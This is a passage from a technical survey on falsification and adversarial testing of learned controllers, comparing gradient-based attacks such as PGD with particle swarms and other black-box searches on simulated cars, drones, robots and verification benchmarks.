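The reused change did as much damage as 500 separate ones and needed about 141,000 queries instead of 7 million. Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the damage came from the change's pattern, not its size. This result comes from one network on one simulator and may not generalise, but it suggests that a tester should try a fixed change before anything more complicated. Pan and colleagues also reduced the queries per image to about 3,500 by looking for sensitive pixels near those they had already found. With this method, the attack on each frame left a reward of 43.

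In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023) attacked two controllers that drive on a simulated motorway using the positions and speeds of surrounding cars rather than an image. The attack computes a new change to these readings at every time step. It estimates the gradient from small random changes and refines the result up to 100 times before each command. It pushed one controller towards always accelerating, and the other towards full throttle and a right turn. The average reward fell from 311 to 108 for the first controller and from 233 to 45 for the second. Further training on attacked readings barely improved these results.

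The changes in that experiment may not have been small. Zhang, Azad and colleagues penalised large changes but set no strict limit. They tuned the attack to stay within 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they describe as a 10 per cent deviation. The scale covers positions from −100 to 100 m, so a change of 0.2 in one position would be 20 m. They report only rewards, not the number of collisions, although the attacker was trying to cause a collision.

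### Disturbed motor commands

Motor commands usually have far fewer dimensions than camera images, so they suit population methods better. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, disturbed the joints of two simulated walking robots. The four-legged Ant has eight joints and the two-legged Humanoid 17, and reinforcement learning had taught both to walk forward. Each joint $i$ received

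$$a'_{i,t} = (1 + \delta_i)\,a_{i,t}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

instead of the commanded torque $a_{i,t}$. The factor stayed the same for the whole run, as it might with a faulty or badly modelled motor. For the Ant, the entire search therefore had eight variables.

Otomo and colleagues compared random search, differential evolution and a gradient estimated from small changes to one joint at a time. They scored each candidate change by its average reward over 100 simulations, because the starting state and the controller's choices were partly random. With 120 individuals, each generation of differential evolution needed at least 12,000 simulations for the Ant. All three methods had the same computing time, almost 21 hours for the Ant and 37.5 hours for the Humanoid.

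Differential evolution found the most damaging change for the Ant, and did so fastest. Rewards fell substantially once the torques could deviate by 30 per cent or more. With a limit of 50 per cent, the worst change increased the torque at both joints of three legs by 33 to 49 per cent and left the fourth leg almost unchanged. Otomo and colleagues observed that the extra force unbalanced the robot and tended to make it fall.

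None of the methods found a harmful change for the Humanoid, even at 50 per cent, and differential evolution did no better than random search. Otomo and colleagues conclude that the Humanoid is robust, perhaps because it fell often during training and learned to avoid falling. That is plausible, but an average over 100 runs can hide a change that makes the robot fall only occasionally. A particle swarm could replace differential evolution here with the same variables, limits and score, but it is unknown whether it would find more harmful changes.

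Simple rules can reveal a good deal without a search. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) disturbed the readings or commands of controllers trained with five algorithms for five simulated robots. A rule determined the size and direction of each disturbance, for example always opposite to the current command. They ran 100 episodes for each of six random seeds.

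Up to a size of 50 per cent, changes to the sensor readings were about as harmful as changes to the motor commands, and sometimes more harmful. Beyond that, larger changes to the readings did little further harm, while larger changes to the commands kept reducing the reward. For the HalfCheetah robot, the reward fell most steeply within the first 10 per cent of change to the readings. A tester who tries only large sensor errors may therefore miss the range in which the controller is most sensitive.

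Disturbances that opposed the command usually did the most damage. For the Ant, however, opposing disturbances raised the reward for most training algorithms, and disturbances in the same direction as the command were among the most harmful. The worst change Otomo and colleagues found for the Ant also strengthened the torques. Liu, Lee and Sarkar suggest that the Ant may differ because it moves in three dimensions, while the other robots move only in a plane.

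They also tried attacks that use the network's gradients. Some of the most robust controllers under the simple rules had been trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, but these controllers lost much of their reward when a gradient-based attack slightly changed their commands. The size of the changes was measured differently for the two kinds of attack, so the losses are not directly comparable. Still, a controller that withstands noise and simple rules may be vulnerable to an optimised disturbance.

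### Why lost reward is not lost safety

Most of these experiments measured reward, which the controllers had learned to maximise. The Ant's reward, for example, is its forward speed plus a constant, minus penalties for torque and hard impacts. The torque penalty grows with the square of the torque, so 45 per cent more torque in a joint more than doubles the penalty for that joint. The Ant would therefore lose reward even if it never stumbled. This may account for part of the Ant results above, although Otomo and colleagues did see the robot fall.

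The opposite can also happen. A car that earns reward for speed may earn more of it by driving dangerously. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, analyse this for safe reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The cost might count the steps on which a car is too fast or outside its lane. For a controller $\pi$ and an attack $\nu$ on its readings, they measure two changes:

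$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} = V_c(\pi \circ \nu) - V_c(\pi), \qquad \Delta_{\text{reward}} = V_r(\pi \circ \nu) - V_r(\pi)$$

Here $V_c$ and $V_r$ are the expected total cost and reward, with later steps counting less, and $\pi \circ \nu$ is the controller acting on altered readings. An attack is effective if it raises the cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues call it stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward, because an operator who watches only the reward will not notice the attack.

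An attack can make a controller unsafe by altering its sensor readings so that it gets more reward. If the controller already has the highest reward possible within the cost limit, any behaviour with a higher reward must break that limit. Training rarely finds this exact optimum, but Liu, Guo and colleagues found that attacks designed to maximise reward were still very effective in practice, while attacks designed to minimise it did not always cause violations.

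A particle swarm would optimise any score it was given, even one that doesn't measure safety. A safety test should therefore use the swarm to minimise the safety margin and, at most, record reward separately.

### An attack on controllers trained for safety

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, measured cost and reward separately. Their attacker cannot inspect or query the controller. The attacker uses 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task to build a substitute controller, a model of the vehicle's motion and an estimate of which states are unsafe. At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls each one back within the limits, finds a change that these models predict will be harmful. The attack then adds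 this change to the real controller's readings.

They tested it on two simulated cars and two drones in runs of up to 300 steps, and on a fifth task with longer runs in a driving simulator. Their safety measure was roughly the number of steps with a violation. With the largest permitted changes, its average rose from 0.1 to 257 for a car that had to stay within a corridor and a speed limit, and from 0 to 256 for a drone with the same kind of task. It rose only from 0.01 to 12 in the driving simulator, where only speeding counted as a violation.

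The reward in the driving simulator fell only slightly, from 257 without an attack to 247 under the strongest one. The drone's results are a bigger problem for a search that minimises reward. Small changes left the drone with a reward of 829 and a cost of 9, while large ones left it with a reward of 964 and a cost of 256, so the search would select the small changes even though they were nearly harmless.

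Total cost can also be misleading. In a task where another drone flies in circles, larger changes raised the share of steps with violations from 9 to 26 per cent. But they also raised the share of runs that ended early from 4 to 94 per cent, so total cost fell at the larger limits. A tester who scores runs by the number of violations should also record how long each run lasted. The minimum safety margin avoids this problem if the simulator records the state that ended the run.

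The attack did more damage than random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 combinations of task and limit. In the other three, noise was at least as harmful, so even elaborate attacks should be compared with random noise. Fan and colleagues also tried the attack on a small robot car on an indoor track. The car left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, none of 5 with random noise, and none of 20 without any change.

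A separate network compresses the robot's camera image into 128 numbers. The controller reads these along with the robot's speed and rate of turn, and the attack changes all 130 numbers. A particle swarm could search such a compressed description much more easily than the pixels, but some changes to it may not correspond to any image the camera could produce. The experiment assumes an attacker inside the robot's image-processing software, not one who alters what the camera captures.

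Fan and colleagues then attacked controllers that other researchers had trained to resist disturbed readings. The table gives the average cost for three of the simulated tasks, all with the same limit on the changes:

| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Attacks that maximise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Attacks that maximise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
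| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty for sensitivity, best version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Training with attacks or noise helped the car but made the drone in the corridor do worse than it did with no defence. A penalty for sensitivity, which discourages the controller from changing its output when its readings change slightly, worked on all three tasks. This fits a bound from Liu, Guo and colleagues that shrinks as the controller becomes less sensitive. If the controller's choice of action changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the readings, altering one reading by up to $\epsilon$ raises the expected future cost by at most an amount proportional to $L\epsilon$.

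The penalty also made the controllers worse at their task. For the drone in the corridor, the reward without any attack fell from 1,137 to 553. Fan and colleagues found a milder trade-off in cars that another training method had taught to drive more slowly. The slower cars' reward was 7 to 15 per cent lower, and they had no violations at the two smaller limits. At the largest limit, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

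## Swarm search compared with gradient-based attacks

A particle swarm uses one number from each simulation, the safety margin. A gradient-based attack also uses the slope of the margin to work out how to change every input at once. If the slope is accurate and leads to a failure, the attack needs far fewer simulations than a swarm. But in a closed loop, the slope may be unavailable, misleading or practically zero.

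### Projected gradient descent step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard gradient-based attack on neural networks. A search for a low safety margin $\rho$ goes as follows.

1. Start at the unaltered input, or at a random point very close to it.
2. Compute the derivative of the margin with respect to each input variable. Together these derivatives form the gradient, $\nabla\rho$.
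3. Move every variable by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Pull any variable that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
5. Simulate the new input. Stop if the margin is negative or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pull back into the permitted set,

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\bigl[\,z_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\rho(z_k))\,\bigr]$$

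The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so a variable with a small derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative.

Take the car that always brakes at 6 m/s², and suppose it has to cope with any start within 2 m/s of 20 m/s and within 2 m of a 40 m gap. The margin is $d_0 - v_0^2/12$. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the gap and $-v_0/6$ with respect to the speed, so PGD lowers the gap and raises the speed. With steps of 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s, the search runs like this:

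| Step | Initial speed (m/s) | Initial gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 40.0 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 38.4 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 38.0 | −2.33 |

The second step gives a counterexample. If the search continued, the third step would go to 22.4 m/s and 37.6 m, which is outside the permitted rectangle, and the projection would move it back to the corner, the worst start in the rectangle. Starts that lead to a crash fill about 5 per cent of the rectangle, so random sampling would need about 21 simulations on average to find one.

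Researchers usually apply PGD to the controller's output at a single moment, because this requires only the network's own gradient. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, did this with simulated racing cars whose controllers choose each action at random from a learned distribution. PGD altered the sensor readings by up to 0.1 to push the chosen action away from the original one. Each step was 2/255, so 13 steps were enough to reach the limit. The table gives the cars' average reward in three tasks, where a lower reward means a more effective attack:

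| Attack | Reach a goal | Drive in a circle | Press buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| One gradient step | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| PGD on the whole distribution, 100 steps | 20.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |

Fifty steps of PGD reduced reward less than a single step did, probably because the score compares one randomly chosen action with another, so part of each gradient is noise. When Duan and colleagues scored the change in the whole distribution of actions instead, the same kind of search became much more effective. A swarm that used the original score would have had the same problem. The experiment measured only reward, not collisions.

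### The gradient of a whole run

To attack the safety margin itself, the tester needs to know how a change at the start affects the plant many steps later. Let $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ describe one step of the plant, with the command $u_t = \pi(x_t)$ from the controller. A small change in the state at one step changes the next state by the matrix

$$A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}$$

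The first term is the plant's own response, and the second is the effect of the controller's reaction. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final state is a product with one matrix for every time step:

$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0} = A_{T-1}\,A_{T-2}\cdots A_1\,A_0$$

For the braking car with constant braking, every matrix is the same as long as the car is moving:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.05 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{67} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3.35 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

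From 20 m/s the car stops after about 67 steps. The top right entry of the product means that each extra metre per second of initial speed reduces the final gap by 3.35 m. This agrees with the formula for the margin, whose derivative is $-20/6$, or about −3.33.

If $h(x)$ is the signed distance to the unsafe set and $t^*$ the critical time, when that distance is smallest, the gradient of the margin with respect to the starting state is

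$$\nabla\rho = A_0^{\mathsf T} A_1^{\mathsf T} \cdots A_{t^*-1}^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla h(x_{t^*})$$

A program computes this from right to left, backwards in time. The same pass also gives the derivative with respect to the disturbance at any step, so one backward pass covers the whole disturbance signal. The derivative is zero for any disturbance after the critical time.

### When the slope is tiny, huge or hidden

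Long products of matrices tend to shrink or grow very quickly. If every step reduces the difference between two runs by 10 per cent, then after 100 steps, or five seconds, $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ of it remains, so a difference of 1 m becomes 0.03 mm. A controller that corrects errors well has this effect, so a vanishing gradient may correctly reflect that the starting state has almost no influence on the state five seconds later. The sign function still gives a full-sized step when the derivative is tiny, but small errors in the simulator can then determine its direction.

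If each time step increases a small difference in state by 10 per cent, the difference grows by a factor of $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$ over 100 steps. The gradient then predicts that a change of 1 mm at the start moves the final state by 13.8 m. This prediction holds only for changes far smaller than any realistic search step, and the safety margin may rise and fall many times within one such step. A swarm can't follow these fluctuations either, but it compares scores over larger distances, so it can still make progress if the margin also has a broad trend.

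Saturation also hides the slope. Many controllers use the function tanh to keep their output commands between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0002 at an input of 5. If such a network commands almost full braking with an internal value of 5, lowering that value by 0.1 barely affects the brakes. The gradient with respect to the sensor readings is therefore very small, even though lowering the value to −5 would release the brakes completely. A swarm can find readings that do this if they are within the allowed limits and a particle happens to jump far enough.

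Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for every negative input, can have a slope of exactly zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then leaves the input unchanged. A failed gradient attack on a saturated controller is therefore weak evidence that the controller is safe. The tester can restart PGD from random points across the permitted range, or attack the value just before the tanh, where saturation hasn't flattened the slope.

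### What a gradient costs

If the simulator is differentiable and the network's weights are available, computing a gradient takes one forward run and one backward pass. Together these usually take about as long as a few ordinary runs, however many variables the search has.

Without derivatives, the tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences. This means simulating the current input, changing one variable slightly, simulating again, and repeating this for every variable. For $n$ variables, one gradient takes $n + 1$ simulations. In the PGD example above, the search would find its first crash with seven simulations: three for each of two gradients and one for the final check. The cost grows quickly with the number of variables:

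| Variables | Simulations per gradient | Gradient steps from 5,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1,666 |
| 10 | 11 | 454 |
| 60 | 61 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 4 |

With a budget of 5,000 simulations, a swarm of 50 particles can run for 100 rounds, however many variables there are. But 100 rounds may achieve little when there are 1,000 variables. AdversarialPSO, the swarm attack on image classifiers, needed several modifications to handle thousands of variables.

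Some simulators can start from any state the tester chooses. The tester can then estimate each matrix $A_t$ by repeating a single time step with small changes, which takes less computation than repeating whole runs. With one disturbance, the braking car needs four repetitions per step: two for the state, one for the command and one for the disturbance. The complete gradient then takes about as much computation as five runs, even if the disturbance has 100 separate values, compared with 101 runs for whole-run differences.

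### Gradient search through a learned closed loop

Yaghoubi and Fainekos use the step-by-step approximations that Simulink supplies. Their program works backwards from the critical time to find how the starting state and the disturbance should change. It increases the step size if the new run has a lower margin and reduces the step size otherwise.

The test used a model of a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The network keeps an internal memory, so the closed loop has six network states as well as the plant's five. The search could vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01. To violate the requirement, it had to push the pressure outside the range 87 to 87.5 between 30 and 35 seconds into the run.

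Gradient search alone failed from three different starting signals. Each time, it reduced the margin from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero. This may be partly because the program minimises the squared distance to the nearest violating state, and the gradient of a squared distance shrinks as the distance does. The gradient at 0.0003 is almost 700 times smaller than at 0.2.

The combination of gradient search with a global method worked much better. Yaghoubi and Fainekos used uniform random sampling and simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result in order to leave a local optimum. The gradient search took over whenever the global method had failed to improve many times in a row. Each search had 60 seconds:

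| Method | Violations found in 50 searches | Average simulations | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 600 | over 60 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 600 | over 60 |
| Random sampling with gradient search | 50 | 87 | 15.8 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient search | 50 | 62 | 13.1 |

The advantage of using gradients is slightly smaller in running time than in number of simulations. Searches took about 0.2 seconds per simulation with gradients and 0.1 without, and the extra time seems to have come from computing the linear approximations. The result is still strong evidence that gradients can help in a closed loop with a learned controller, but it comes from one small system with smooth activation functions, and the method does not apply directly to networks with ReLUs. The violations were also tiny, with an average margin of about −0.002. The experiment did not include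 a particle swarm, which might have done better than the two black-box methods that failed.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a gradient attack that avoids the long product of matrices. The neural controller regulates the voltage of a solar installation in a small local power grid, and the voltage must stay within 3 per cent of its target. A second network, the critic, learned during training to predict the total future reward of an action. The attack uses the critic's gradient to find a direction in which the predicted reward falls. It tries nearby states at several random distances in that direction and keeps a state if the controller's action there could make the grid unsafe.

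From 100,000 initial states, the attack found 8 dangerous states in one configuration of the grid, 6 in another and 5 in a third. Simulations confirmed that the neural controller violated the voltage limit when started from each of these 19 states. A safety mechanism that hands control to a simpler, proven controller prevented all of these violations.

A success rate of at most 0.008 per cent may mean that the controller is good or that the attack is weak. The critic only estimates future reward, so its gradient may point away from the real failures. Damare and colleagues did not test random states, which might have been dangerous just as often. The attack could also change the state by up to 0.05, although one of the two currents that the controller reads started training runs between −0.001 and 0.001. Some of the 19 states may therefore lie outside the range covered in training. A particle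 swarm would be easy to run here because there are only two readings to vary, but the study doesn't include one.

### A swarm and PGD in the same competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It describes the results of a yearly competition for tools that check neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a permitted range for its inputs, a requirement on its outputs and a time limit. A tool can prove the requirement or find an input that violates it, and the organisers check every violation by running the network. These tests concern a network's output for one input, so a violation does not show that the controlled system would crash.

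SobolBox is a black-box tool that includes a particle swarm. It first evaluates the network on a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the input range more evenly than random points do. If no point violates the requirement, SobolBox selects the regions with the most extreme outputs and searches them with a particle swarm and L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based method that also estimates how the gradient changes. Finally, it uses Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's decisions, to look for violations around the best points.

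SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries to prove the requirement. Another tool, n2v, also includes PGD. SuperSimple and SobolBox ran on the same type of machine, with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. The table shows how many violations each tool found in the problem sets that SobolBox entered. "Best" is the highest number that any tool in the competition found.

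| Problem set | Input variables | Best | SobolBox | SuperSimple | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 5 | 47 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| cgan | 5 | 12 | 10 | – | 6 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 17 | 17 | – | 17 |
| dist_shift | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| metaroom | 5,376 | 6 | 4 | – | 5 |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| safenlp | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 | 644 |
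| sat_relu | 2–100 | 50 | 49 | 34 | 50 |
| tllverifybench | 2 | 12 | 12 | – | 12 |

The organisers list no result for SuperSimple on four of these sets, as they do when a tool times out on every problem. On the seven sets with results for both tools, SuperSimple found 749 violations and SobolBox found 312. SuperSimple's lead comes entirely from safenlp, a set in which networks classify sentences. On the other six sets, SobolBox found 109 violations and SuperSimple found 87.

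Two of the sets are closely related to learned controllers. The acasxu networks advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, and SobolBox found four more violations in them than either PGD tool. Each cersyve network combines a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls and a learned safety certificate, and all three tools found all six violations in that set.

SobolBox's lead in the other sets has little to do with particle swarms. The inputs in sat_relu are really yes/no variables, so SobolBox switches to a search that doesn't use a swarm. In ml4acopf, the size of the permitted changes was chosen so that simple PGD would not easily find a violation, which largely explains SuperSimple's result of zero.

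The swarm may not have found even the four extra violations in acasxu. Ladner and colleagues report how long each tool took on each problem. When SobolBox found no violation in an acasxu problem, its whole procedure usually took about 66 seconds. Of the first five problems that do have a violation, it found violations in three, each in less than half a second. These short times suggest that the initial Sobol points already included the violations and the swarm never ran. Measuring the swarm's contribution would require running SobolBox with and without it.

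The safenlp result has several possible explanations. The time limit for safenlp was only 20 seconds per problem, which may have been too short for SobolBox's full procedure. SobolBox also looks for extreme values of the outputs, whereas a violation in safenlp occurs when one output exceeds another, which can happen far from those extremes. The networks are small, so PGD can take many steps within the time limit. PGD found every known violation, even though the developers had trained these networks to resist it.

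PGD can also miss violations. The soundnessbench set contains violations deliberately hidden from attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, n2v found 14 and the best tool found 45. SobolBox did not enter this benchmark.

### Designing a controller instead of breaking one

Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, compared gradient descent with a particle swarm on a related problem. Their controllers choose actions at random because their sensors can't distinguish some situations. The task is to design a controller, which is called synthesis, by setting the probabilities so that the system meets a target, such as reaching its goal with a probability of at least 0.9. As in falsification, the search varies a list of numbers within limits and stops as soon as a score passes a threshold.

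The score here is an expected value over all possible runs, which a program computes exactly by solving a system of linear equations. One further system for each probability gives the exact derivative. The best gradient method, Momentum-Sign, updates a probability $x$ by

$$v' = 0.9\,v + 0.1\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

where $f$ is the score to be raised. This is the swarm's velocity formula with the gradient in place of the two random pulls. Projection was the best way to keep the probabilities within their limits.

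Momentum-Sign was faster than the particle swarm on every problem. In some cases the swarm program stopped with an error before searching, so part of the difference comes from the software. The problems also favoured gradients. They had between about 100 and 30,000 variables, and Heck and colleagues left out the usual examples with only two or four, where a swarm would have had its best chance. In several problems, many variables had their best values at a limit, which a method that follows the sign of the slope reaches quickly. The result supports using gradients when the score is smooth and has many variables and exact derivatives, but a crash test in a black-box simulator has none of these advantages.

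### Combining a swarm with gradients

A swarm explores widely but is slow to settle on the exact lowest point, while gradient descent is fast near a minimum but stays in the valley where it started. Gurudeo (2026), in *Adaptive Hybrid Particle Swarm Optimization with Gradient Descent*, tested a combination on standard test functions. After each ordinary swarm update, every particle also takes a gradient step. A weight $a$ sets the size of that step according to how far the swarm has contracted:

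$$a = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{5(D/D_0 - 0.3)}}$$

Here $D$ is the current spread of the particles and $D_0$ is their initial spread. The weight is 0.13 at first, 0.55 when the spread has fallen to 30 per cent of $D_0$, and 0.84 when all particles are at the same point.

The method estimates gradients by central differences, which means evaluating a small change up and a small change down in each variable. With 10 variables, each particle needs 21 evaluations per round instead of one. A swarm of 30 particles therefore makes 315,000 evaluations in 500 rounds, compared with 15,000 for an ordinary swarm of the same size.

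The best hybrid ranked ahead of the ordinary swarm when both ran for the same number of rounds, but when both used the same number of evaluations, the ordinary swarm won 21 of 40 comparisons and the hybrid won 8. The hybrid kept its advantage mainly on functions with smooth valleys. Gurudeo used $c_1 = c_2 = 2$ and lowered the inertia weight from 0.9 to 0.4. The ordinary swarm might do even better with other settings, because by Poli's condition these make it unstable until the weight falls below 0.5, four-fifths of the way through the search.

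Comparing the methods at an equal number of evaluations is right when the simulator is a black box. If the simulator supplies derivatives, computing a gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs, instead of 20 extra runs, and the hybrid may well perform better.

In the same tests, a hybrid with a fixed step size overshot further and further on a function with steep penalties at the edge of the permitted range. It ended with a score of $7.6 \times 10^7$, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary swarm. The same could happen in safety testing, because a tester who penalises unrealistic inputs creates similarly steep penalties. Gradient methods that adapt their step size, or that use only the sign of the slope, reduce this risk.

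An estimated slope can also be wrong if the change used to calculate it is too small. Gurudeo changes each variable by $10^{-8}$, which works for exact formulas. But if a simulator calculates the margin only to within a micrometre, the estimated slope can be wrong by as much as 100 m per unit of input, so a physical simulator needs much larger changes.

Giving gradient steps to only the best particle is usually enough. With 50 particles and 10 variables, central differences require 20 extra simulations per round for one particle and 1,000 for the whole swarm. If the swarm has several species, the tester can also start PGD from the best point in each. Researchers have also run PGD and a particle swarm together on the controller of a levitated magnet to collect failures for retraining.

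### Choosing between them

None of the experiments above gives PGD and an ordinary swarm the same learned controller, the same safety margin and the same number of closed-loop simulations. The evidence for the following choices is therefore uneven:

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives available, smooth score, many variables | Gradient search from many starting points | Good for single networks and for randomised controllers. In a learned closed loop, only one small system. |
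| Derivatives available, several separate valleys | Global search, then gradient steps from the best points | Good on the steam condenser, but with random sampling and annealing as the global search. |
| No derivatives, up to perhaps 20 variables | Particle swarm or another black-box search | Moderate, mostly from test functions. |
| Saturated outputs or jumps in the margin | Particle swarm, or gradient search with many restarts | Mainly a theoretical argument. |
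| No derivatives, thousands of variables | Fewer variables, or a surrogate model with gradients | Moderate, mostly from attacks on sensor readings. |

If derivatives are available, a quick test can show whether they are useful. The tester computes the gradient at a few starting points, takes one step from each of the size planned for the search, and compares the predicted change in the margin with the simulated one. In the braking example, the predicted drop in the margin after the first step is 3.47 m and the simulated drop is 3.52 m. These agree closely, so PGD is the better choice. If the prediction is badly wrong for most of the starting points, or zero for all of them, a swarm is the better choice.

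## Swarm search compared with other black-box searches

Particle swarm optimisation is one of several search methods that need only the safety margin from each simulation, so they can be used when the simulator supplies no useful derivatives. These methods differ in how they use past results to choose the next input, which affects how many simulations they need to find a first crash.

### How other searches choose inputs

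Random sampling draws every input independently and ignores all earlier results. If a share $q$ of the permitted inputs leads to a violation, $N$ simulations find at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

With 5,000 random simulations, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99 per cent if one input in 1,000 fails, and 39 per cent if one in 10,000 does. Random simulations can all run at the same time, and the share that fails is an estimate of $q$, the probability that a random input fails. The share of crashes in a swarm search is a poor estimate of $q$, because the search moves particles towards inputs where the margin is low.

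Simulated annealing keeps one current input, changes it slightly at random and simulates the result. It moves to the new input if the margin is lower. If the margin is higher by $\Delta$, it still moves with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, so the search accepts fewer steps that raise the margin. With $\Delta = 1$ m, the probability is 61 per cent at $T = 2$ m and 14 per cent at $T = 0.5$ m. Because it has only one current input, a single search cannot use 50 machines at once, as a swarm can. Simulated annealing also depends on the scale of the margin, unlike a swarm, because multiplying every margin by ten makes the search much less likely to accept a step that raises it.

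CMA-ES draws each generation of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution with centre $\mu$, step size $\lambda$ and covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the variables change together. In the simplified form that Yancosek and Baheri (2024) give in *BEACON*, the best few inputs of a generation determine the next centre and matrix:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda^2 C), \qquad \mu' = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad C' = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \mu')(x_i - \mu')^{\mathsf T}$$

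Suppose the five best starts for the car that brakes at 6 m/s² are near misses at 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 m/s, with gaps of 34, 38, 41, 45 and 49 m. CMA-ES computes their covariance, in which each extra metre per second goes with about 3.7 m of extra gap, and spreads the next generation along this slanted line. A swarm has no covariance matrix and draws separate random factors for speed and gap, which makes a narrow slanted region harder to follow. However, a swarm with several species can search several regions at once, whereas CMA-ES has a single centre.

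Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all past results and uses it to predict the margin $m(x)$ for any untried input, with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to simulate the input with the lowest value of $m(x) - k\,\sigma(x)$, where $k$ sets the weight given to uncertainty. With $k = 2$, an input with a predicted margin of 5 m and an uncertainty of 3 m scores −1 m, so it is chosen over one with a predicted margin of 3 m and an uncertainty of 0.5 m, which scores 2 m. A swarm stores only the best positions, whereas Bayesian optimisation also uses the results of bad trials, so it suits slow simulators and searches limited to perhaps a few hundred runs. Doubling the number of past trials makes the exact Gaussian process calculation take about eight times as long, and the model works poorly if the margin changes abruptly or there are many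 variables.

### Four searches on the same controllers

Song and colleagues compared several search methods on learned controllers, using their benchmark of nine industrial models, which include adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and an engine's fuel control. They trained controllers for these models by reinforcement learning and searched for violations of a hard safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. They gave each search 300 simulations and repeated it 30 times.

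Two of the methods, CMA-ES and global Nelder–Mead, came from a tool called Breach. Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of points by replacing the worst one, and the global version repeats this from different places. The other two methods, simulated annealing and SOAR, came from a tool called S-TaLiRo. SOAR fits statistical models to past results and restarts when progress slows. The table gives the number of successful searches out of 30, with the training algorithm after each task:

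| Learned controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

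No method was best in every case, even on the same task. Nelder–Mead did better than CMA-ES on one cruise controller and worse on another. All four methods nearly always succeeded on lane keeping, so those results show little difference between them.

Part of the difference may come from the tools. Only the two Breach methods found violations on both learned fuel controllers in the table. On the traditional fuel controller, the two S-TaLiRo methods succeeded in 9 and 11 searches, while the Breach methods succeeded in none. Simulated annealing and SOAR work very differently, so their similar results suggest that something else in the tools mattered, such as how they build input signals or their default settings.

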